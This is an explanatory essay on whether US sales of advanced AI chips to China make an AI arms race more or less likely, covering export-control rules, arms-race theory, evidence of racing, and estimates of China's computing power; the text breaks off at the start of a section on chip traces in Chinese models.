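# Does selling advanced AI chips to a rival state reduce or increase the risk of an arms race?

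## AI chips, export controls and the two opposing arguments

AI chips are processors built to train and run large artificial-intelligence models. American companies design most of the leading ones, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China, its main competitor in AI, and it has changed the terms several times. The policy raises the more general question of whether a state that controls a technology (the supplier) makes an arms race more or less likely by selling it to a competing state (the rival).

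An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up its capability mainly because the other does. With AI, the danger goes beyond weapons because a company or government that fears falling behind may skip tests and safeguards to finish a system sooner. Some people oppose selling advanced chips to a rival state because they want to keep it well behind, while others support sales to keep it dependent on the seller and less alarmed.

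### What an AI chip does

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images for games, which requires doing the same small calculation on many points at once. AI models need much the same ability, because a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and making and using it both consist mainly of multiplying tables of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the specialised units that Nvidia, the dominant American designer, introduced in 2017 to do this. In one tick of the chip's clock, each unit multiplies two four-by-four tables and adds a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add operations. A chip holds hundreds of these units, and its clock ticks more than a billion times a second.

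To train a model, chips run text or images through it, measure the error in its output, adjust its weights slightly and repeat. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips must exchange results constantly, so the links between them matter too. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer requests. A single answer takes little computation, but a service with millions of users needs a great many chips. When a model is running, memory often limits its speed, because the chips must repeatedly move the weights from memory to their calculating units. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's chips doubled their speed on 16-bit numbers every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which data moves) took more than three years to double. American regulators now limit bandwidth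 as well as calculating speed.

Computing power, often called compute, is the amount of calculation that a country or company can do with its AI chips. More compute allows larger models, more experiments and more users. Good algorithms and data also matter, but developers still have to buy more chips because the computing demand of large models is growing faster than chips improve. It doubles every 6 to 10 months, according to figures cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues. China is weakest in chips. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* says China matches or beats the United States in engineering talent and energy but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. That number is a journalist's estimate, and others would give a smaller one. Few would dispute that chips are the input a foreign government can most easily withhold.

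### Selling chips and selling the machines that make them

Nvidia designs its chips and sends the designs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes them using production processes tailored to Nvidia's chips. TSMC depends on machines from a few firms, mostly Dutch, Japanese and American. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. China's strongest AI chips are the Ascend chips from Huawei, a telecommunications company.

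A chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, and newer products overtake it within a few years, so a rival that relies on imported chips has to keep buying them. If it can buy the right chip-making machines instead, it can produce chips year after year, learn from using the machines, and perhaps stop needing the supplier. The machines also need spare parts and skilled maintenance, which gives their makers some leverage even after delivery. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, warn that if Japan and the Netherlands dropped their own restrictions on machines, Chinese chipmakers could quickly catch up with foreign ones.

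Refusing to sell chips to a rival therefore has more effect if the rival also cannot get the machines to make them, because it cannot soon fill the gap. If it can get the machines, refusal mostly moves orders to its own factories. The United States has tried to restrict both chips and machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, said in a statement that its October 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them.

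### Licences and remote access

An export control is a rule that forbids selling a good or service abroad or requires a licence, which is the government's permission for particular transactions. The American controls on AI chips are mostly licence requirements, so their effect depends heavily on how officials treat applications. Officials start from refusal under a "presumption of denial" and from no fixed answer under "case-by-case review". A government can open or close a market by switching between the two, without changing the list of controlled goods. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which allows the United States to regulate chips made in Taiwan.

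The bureau uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 calculates at the same speed but has more and faster memory.

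A company can also use chips without owning them, by renting the computing power of a data centre in another country. This is called remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the bureau used to advise that such services fell outside its rules, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them instead. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google.

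Rented chips can train a model as well as owned ones. The supplier keeps more control over rented chips because it can end a rental but can hardly take back a chip it has sold. Chinese companies have, however, needed a licence to buy chips through subsidiaries abroad since November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises the bureau's guidance confirming this requirement.

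### The American rules since October 2022

Washington has both tightened and loosened these rules. The original rule dates from 7 October 2022. A year later the bureau revised the controls on chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and those on machines in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and it refined both in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). In December 2025, after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump changed course and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, as Financial Express (2026) reports. The bureau put this into effect in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The most recent change, in November 2026, tightened the rules again. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),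 sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter control but says it has advanced "in fits and starts".

| Date | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls: licence requirements for advanced AI chips and chip-making machines bound for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 October 2023 | Wider controls on chips, in force from 17 November, and a separate rule on machines | Bureau of Industry and Security |
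| 5 December 2024 | Further controls on machines and chips, including some foreign-made products | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 13 January 2025 | Diffusion rule: licence requirement for the whole world, with three groups of countries | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China; sales stop | Nvidia's announcement |
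| May 2025 | Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Morrison Foerster |
| July 2025 | Reversal on the H20: the government tells Nvidia that it will grant licences | Nvidia's announcement |
| December 2025 | Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers | Financial Express |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips; cap on sales to China at 50% of US sales; testing in the United States. A 25% tariff applies as well | Bureau of Industry and Security; for the tariff, Financial Express |
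| 31 May 2026 | Guidance: the licence requirement follows Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide | Crowell & Moring |
| 16 November 2026 | Interim rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, in force from 19 November; formal repeal of the diffusion rule | Morrison Foerster |

The diffusion rule changed little for China, which already faced a presumption of denial. It targeted the rest of the world, through which chips and rented computing power reached China. Eighteen close allies could buy without limit. Most other countries could each receive up to 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That equals about 50,000 H100-equivalents, a unit for adding up different chips by comparing each with one H100. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy read the rule as a compromise among controlling powerful AI, promoting American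 products, and gaining leverage over countries that want them. Chip companies and several American partners protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule.

The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The 50% cap applies to each product separately and rises with American sales of that product, with no absolute ceiling. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment to confirm what the chips can do, but the tests cannot show how the buyer will use them. Because the easier review applies only to exports from the United States, chips made in Taiwan pass through the US on their way to China, which allowed the American government to collect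 the tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the new policy could shrink the performance gap between the best chips on the market and the best that restricted countries may buy, from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This calculation compares the theoretical performance of individual chips. Beijing let in only some of the permitted chips, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026.

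The November rule deals with renting. It requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this with the computing power of about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, with an exception for American companies. The bureau explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

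The bureau also maintains that renting to Chinese companies on this scale had been illegal since 2023. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deals open to dispute. In the same announcement, the bureau credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* interprets this as a sign of a split within the government, because the Treasury secretary had accused the Commerce Department of holding back tighter controls.

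China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November by promising unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). One available measure was a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which China had suspended until later that month, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Yet that same week Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and by the Chinese account the two pledged more cooperation on AI. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, as AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports. The deadline for extending the wider trade truce is 10 January 2027. A threat made days before a summit may be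 a bargaining move, so it is weak evidence of how alarmed Beijing is.

### The two arguments

The argument for selling is that if Chinese companies can buy American chips, they will order fewer from Huawei and other domestic makers, which will then earn less and improve more slowly. Chinese developers would also keep writing software for Nvidia's hardware, which would make a later switch expensive and give Washington something it could threaten to withhold. With a supplier willing to trade, Beijing would have less reason to treat AI as a national emergency. That would reduce alarm in Washington too, and developers in both countries could take more time over testing. In public, advocates of sales mostly defend the commercial part of this argument. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his allies say restrictions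 hand the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Neither claim is about whether sales would calm an arms race, so that part of the argument needs separate evidence.

The case for refusing to sell is that each sale gives the rival more computing power. Its developers can then train better models sooner and run more copies of them, some perhaps for its armed forces, and the supplier's lead shrinks. Refusing keeps the lead wide, which leaves time for safety work. A leader with a year in hand can spend part of it on tests and safeguards, but one that is only weeks ahead cuts that work short because it believes any delay will lose it first place. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee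 on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee of the US House of Representatives, welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". He did not say how that lead should be used, and a government could also use it to press its advantage, which would give the rival more to fear.

The case for selling includes two claims about capability, that sales slow Huawei's growth and that switching software is costly. It also includes three claims about motives, that a threat to withhold chips would restrain Beijing, that trade makes Beijing less alarmed and that developers would then test more carefully. The case for refusing mostly concerns capability, from the added computing power to the shrinking lead, and its only claim about motives is that a wide lead encourages caution. Researchers can check the claims about capability, at least roughly,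 against chip counts, factory output and models' test scores. The evidence on motives is weaker and consists of budgets, official statements, companies' behaviour under pressure and the record of earlier races.

Advocates of sales can accept that a chip delivered this year adds to China's computing power this year. They disagree with opponents about the later effects, because China's motives also shape its future capability. If refusing to sell frightens Beijing into spending far more on its own factories, the lead that the refusal was meant to protect may shrink. But if Beijing has already decided to build its own chips whatever Washington does, sales will not delay it, and the supplier will have strengthened its rival for little more than the revenue.

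## Defining an arms race so that it can be measured

People who say that a chip sale will make an arms race more or less likely can mean any of four outcomes. Both countries might build up faster, spending more on chips, factories and data centres. Developers might skip safety tests or safeguards. Armed forces might adopt AI systems before those systems are reliable. Or war might become more likely. These outcomes often rise together, but one can increase without another. The United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals for four decades without fighting each other directly, and a company can skip tests because it fears a competitor in the same city.

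| Outcome | How selling chips could reduce it | How selling chips could increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster build-up | The rival sees less need for a crash programme | The supplier spends more to restore its lead |
| Safety-cutting | Less alarm gives developers in both countries more time | A narrower lead makes the supplier's developers hurry |
| Early military adoption | Generals who expect peace can wait for trials to finish | The rival's armed forces get more computing power |
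| War | The rival has trade to lose | The rival grows strong enough to take risks |

Suppose that the United States sells 100,000 H200s to Chinese cloud companies, and that Beijing, now less worried about supply, trims its subsidies for chip factories. This slows the build-up, but Chinese developers use the chips to narrow the American lead by two months, and an American company responds by cutting three weeks from its testing. The sale improves one outcome and worsens another. Refusing to sell can do the reverse. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The United States would then keep its testing time but face a greater risk of war.

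Whether careful testing is worth extra factory-building depends on which outcome one fears most. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a racing country could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of AI far more capable than people. They consider loss of control potentially the worst because it could mean human extinction. On that view, careful testing is worth a good deal of extra factory-building. A defence ministry may well rank the dangers differently.

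### Action and reaction

In the 1930s the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race with a pair of equations. For two similar countries that spend *x* and *y* on arms each year, their simplest form is:

yearly change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

yearly change in *y* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

The number *k* measures how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, and *a* measures how strongly the burden of its own spending restrains further spending. The last term, *g*, covers every motive that does not depend on the rival's spending. Richardson meant grievances and ambitions, but for AI the term also includes ordinary economic aims.

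If *a* is 0.4, *k* is 0.2 and *g* is $10 billion, each country's spending settles at *g* / (*a* − *k*), or $50 billion a year. If both countries become more alarmed and *k* rises to 0.3, spending settles at $100 billion each. Once *k* reaches 0.4, spending never settles. The equations also distinguish an arms race from two build-ups that happen at the same time. When each country spends $50 billion, the rival's spending accounts for half of the upward pressure on each budget. At $100 billion, it accounts for three-quarters, so each country is building mainly because the other is.

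A chip sale can lower *k* by calming the rival, but it also immediately raises the rival's capability, and the supplier may react to that. Richardson conceded that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Because there is no agreed value of *k* for AI, the equations are useful here for sorting motives.

Whether a reaction is wise is a separate matter. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack, so threats make things worse and reassurance helps. The usual example is Europe before 1914. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and looks for signs of weakness, so concessions encourage it and firmness restrains it. The usual example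 is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s.

The two models have opposite implications for the same sale. If Beijing mainly wants security, access to chips may calm it. If it wants to dominate its region, access rewards and equips it. A government therefore has to judge its rival's aims. Misjudging them does more harm when selling chips than when making a friendly speech, because chips sold to a hostile state keep adding to its computing power for years.

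Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, argued that arming can be a sound response to a threat, even when it leads to an arms race. Whether it is sound depends, in his account, on the balance of power, whether attack is easier than defence, and what each state knows about the other's motives. A state may be right to arm even though its rival will respond, if restraint would leave it less safe. By the same reasoning, refusing to sell chips is sound if withholding the computing power protects the supplier more than the rival's reaction harms it.

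### Why chips are hard to read

A security dilemma is a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Jervis argued that it is most severe when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI chips add another doubt because they are dual-use goods, with civilian and military applications. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, calls the ease of telling the two uses apart "distinguishability". Distinguishability is low for AI chips because a company can run an online shop on the same hardware that a weapons laboratory uses to simulate a missile in flight.

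Kot argues that a supplier judges the buyer's country as well as the product. American officials worry much less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress. Kot gives most weight to how far the state can direct private companies and how closely civilian and military industry work together. Since the 1990s Washington had approved dual-use exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly strengthen its armed forces. That distinction became harder to maintain as Xi tied companies more closely to national security. Checking end users is also slow, and a restricted company can resume buying under a new name. Kot concludes that these difficulties pushed the United States towards controls on exports to China as a whole.

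Such controls create a security dilemma of their own. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said in 2023 that they were not meant to stifle China's economic modernisation. But a rule that stops both hospitals and missile designers from buying a chip looks much the same whether it is meant to weaken the army or the economy. Kot notes that scholars disagree on whether export controls are defensive or offensive. Research he cites finds that public and private institutions are even more closely mixed in American defence innovation than in China's, so Beijing, like Washington, has trouble telling whether the other side's data centres are civilian or military. Kot acknowledges that a single case cannot establish his theory, but the theory does explain why a promise of civilian use reassures so few people in Washington.

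### Are the United States and China racing?

The signs of an arms race are state spending, secrecy, shortened testing, military contracts and unwillingness to discuss limits. None is conclusive, because companies also keep secrets in peaceful industries, and governments subsidise technologies they expect to be profitable. A budget that jumps just after the rival's move is better evidence of a race than one that has grown steadily for ten years.

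Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst whom Kot discusses, proposed a strict test in 2021. He reserves the term "arms race" for abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries, as in Britain and Germany before the First World War. By that standard he found no AI arms race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The request grew rapidly, but in 2024 it was still only about 0.2% of the whole defence request. These figures are now old, and China publishes too little about its military spending for anyone to apply the test properly to both sides.

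Kot prefers a broader definition, in which states compete to develop and adopt AI because they fear falling behind. This suits a technology that companies build mostly for civilian customers, but it can cover almost anything. He cites a count of more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives in 69 countries, and most of those countries are surely not reacting to a particular enemy. The broader definition is useful only with a check on motive. In Richardson's terms, that means asking how much of the build-up is a reaction to a rival's arms (*k*) and how much has other causes (*g*).

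Several researchers believe that on the Chinese side it is nearly all *g*. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at Cambridge, states the claim in the title of his Transformer article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The article draws on *When the Chips are Down* (2026), in which he developed the argument with Liu, Snell and Hashim.

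Much of their evidence concerns who claims there is a race and what they gain from saying so. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with warnings that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests before release, would let China take the lead. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large military contracts.

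Rendall and colleagues find little sign of a race to AGI in Chinese policy. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and aims to spread AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. It has put more effort into applications such as factory automation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. The researchers add that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington's decision to allow H200 sales does not suggest a government determined to win an arms race.

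This evidence varies in strength. A lobbyist who profits from a warning may still be right. Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, but a state could hardly hide a concentration of hundreds of thousands of chips, so the absence of such a concentration is stronger evidence than the absence of a published plan. The point about the H200 is out of date because Rendall and colleagues were writing in October 2026, and the next month the Commerce Department restricted remote access and Nvidia stopped shipping the chips.

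American official documents make a strong case on the other side, at least about American intentions. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI*. Democrats use similar language. In his farewell address, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), President Biden insisted that America and not China must lead the world in AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

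But much of that money is a response to other American companies. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Spending totals cannot distinguish between the two races or measure how much companies would still cut corners on safety if China dropped out.

The Chinese record is more mixed than the sceptics suggest. In 2017 the government set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in investment and official advice that AI leaders avoid travelling to the United States. Beijing has also copied American export-control lists, as Kot describes, which is a clear case of action and reaction. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown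 University, accepts that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but rejects the inference that China has played down AGI.

Both governments talk about limits but have agreed to little. They were considering official talks on AI in the first half of 2026, and Xi and Trump promised more cooperation in November. Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement in June.

The evidence points to a lopsided race. American policy reacts to China openly and often. Chinese policy clearly reacts to the United States over chips and export controls, where American actions have given it cause. The evidence that China is racing for AGI is much thinner, and economic aims explain most of what its government has published. Rendall and colleagues think China may yet feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. The story can also do harm even while it is partly false, because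 companies already use it to argue against safety rules. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the American plan had made life harder for people in China who wanted safeguards.

### What this means for chip sales

People who believe in an AI race can still disagree about whether to sell chips to a rival. David Sacks, who served as Trump's AI adviser, spoke constantly of winning, which he pictured as worldwide use of American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants tighter controls and fears that China could overtake the United States militarily if it builds powerful AI first. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* draws the same contrast between a government preparing for a war fought with AI weapons, for which hard controls make sense, and one seeking economic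 supremacy, which treats AI more like oil.

If there is no race to AGI, the case for controls loses its most urgent argument, and broad controls may help start the race that their supporters fear. The case for sales also weakens, because selling chips can do little to calm a contest that Beijing has not joined and will not stop American companies from cutting back on testing to beat one another. A supplier could still refuse to sell for narrower reasons, such as keeping computing power from the Chinese armed forces.

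Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on AGI would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones. If so, the chip controls may be part of the reason China is not racing, and its restraint might not survive large sales. One could test this by watching what Chinese developers do when they get more chips. If they use them mainly to serve customers, Beijing's economic aims are probably the better explanation for the restraint. If they put most of them into training frontier models, scarcity was holding them back.

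## Estimating how much computing power a decision adds or removes

Whether a sale ends a rival's scarcity of chips depends on how much computing power the rival already has. The basic calculation is an addition:

rival's total = existing stock + new domestic chips + newly smuggled chips + change in rented capacity + (chips sold × H100-equivalents per chip)

The last step is to compare the result with the supplier's own total. Almost every input is an estimate, because Chinese companies do not publish how much computing power they own or rent, and smugglers do not report their sales. Phillips-Robins (2025) points out in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Chinese developers who can buy H200s may stop smuggling or renting some of the chips they would otherwise have used, so a careful estimate subtracts those chips from the computing power the sales add.

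### What the unit leaves out

Analysts usually convert chips to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The H200 counts as one by this measure, and the H20 as about a sixth. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5, going by the tables of smuggling cases in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

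*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes a second index, which Epoch AI built because memory often limits a chip that is running a model. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once during long tasks, given its memory and the links between chips. One GB300, a top Blackwell product, equals eight H200s on this index. The world's installed capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026 by the new index, but 2.6 times by peak speed. The new index is still theoretical because it leaves out software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a GB300 did about half the predicted work.

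Links between chips matter most in training. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, while Nvidia's comparable racks hold 72. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025) projected that Huawei would build fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks.

Software and reliability widen the difference further. Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated at about 80% of the H100's speed, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performs only 60% as well. The best guess in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese laboratories often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the first and largest stage of training. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that developers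 had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips by 2025.

Peak speed therefore overstates the H200's performance relative to the newest American chips and understates it relative to Huawei's. Three million H200s match 1.2 million B200s in peak speed, but only 375,000 GB300s in running models for customers.

### What China has already

A stock is all the computing power available on a given date, and a flow is what arrives during a year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which is a flow. It also estimates that since 2022 about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, which makes the American stock about seven times as large. China's share of the stock is higher than Huawei's output suggests because it includes American chips that Chinese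 companies bought or smuggled in. Rented capacity lasts only as long as the contract, so an estimate should add only the change in rented capacity from year to year.

ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026 by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic output and rented capacity. A colleague then estimated how many chips China's AI services and training would need, and also got 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the second estimate assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are in use at any moment. It divides a minimum need of about 558,000 H100-equivalents by that share. The article gives 10% to 30% as the plausible range, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

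A later estimate is higher. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, put China's access at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and projected 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Both totals include rented chips. Some of the increase since spring is real growth and some probably comes from differences in method, but nothing published shows how much each contributed.

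The supplier's total is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gave a world stock of more than 15 million in January. By April, Epoch AI was treating 660,000 H100-equivalents as about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of 22 million, of which about 16 million would be in the United States. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage at about 16 to one for training alone. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* repeats that ratio without the qualification, so it appears to conflict with the estimate of seven to one, which is based on where the chips are located.

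### What Huawei adds each year

In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations compared the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei. Its middle case assumed Huawei would make 400,000 AI chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. Even after doubling those numbers, it found that Huawei's computing output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The article argues for keeping export controls, but these assumptions favour Huawei and so do not help its case.

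Later estimates support the same conclusion. Epoch AI, in an analysis updated in September 2026, expects Huawei's share to drop to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. According to the Hudson Institute, the Institute for Progress expected Huawei to make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 (the B300 is another Blackwell chip), or 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million expected from American companies. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives a share of less than 1%, based on reports that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest chips. These last two shares look smaller partly because they compare Huawei with all American producers, including Google and AMD.

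The main bottleneck in Huawei's production of AI chips is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that in 2025 Huawei could have the silicon for as many as 1.5 million AI chips but enough memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000. Some of the silicon came from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which made almost three million pieces for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of American export rules. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* says much of Huawei's 2026 production still relied on that stockpile.

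The council now looks too pessimistic about Huawei in expecting none of its chips to beat the H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. According to ServerNews, Huawei has since announced that a version for training, the 960DT, will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. If Huawei delivers, the quality gap will narrow sooner, though the better chip will still need the scarce memory.

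If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, as a B200 does, the Institute for Progress' range for Huawei in 2026 is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's ceiling of 4% works out to about 700,000. Smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon would add roughly a tenth.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power at that time. About 480,000 of the H100-equivalents arrived in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

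The researchers estimated the total in two ways. They first added up the chips alleged to be missing or diverted in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Then they estimated the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling, since the researchers thought the authorities and journalists might have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of all smuggled chips. Two other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined.

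The only figure for 2026 is an assumption by the Institute for Progress, reported by Expansión, that smugglers will take 4% of planned American output, or 276,000 chips. That is 4% of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents mentioned above, so the figure is probably in B300-equivalents too. If so, it equals about 690,000 H100-equivalents, and reading it as a count of H100s would underestimate the flow by more than half.

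Rented capacity is even harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, based on the computing power that remains after American laboratories have rented theirs. The lower end fits press reports better. ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress both estimate about one million in 2026. The institute expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it made that forecast before the November rule on overseas data centres.

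### Numerical traces in Chinese models

A November 2026 study offers evidence that some of these chips reach China's leading developers. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, examined models whose weights anyone can download. Kasanmascheff describes the method in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

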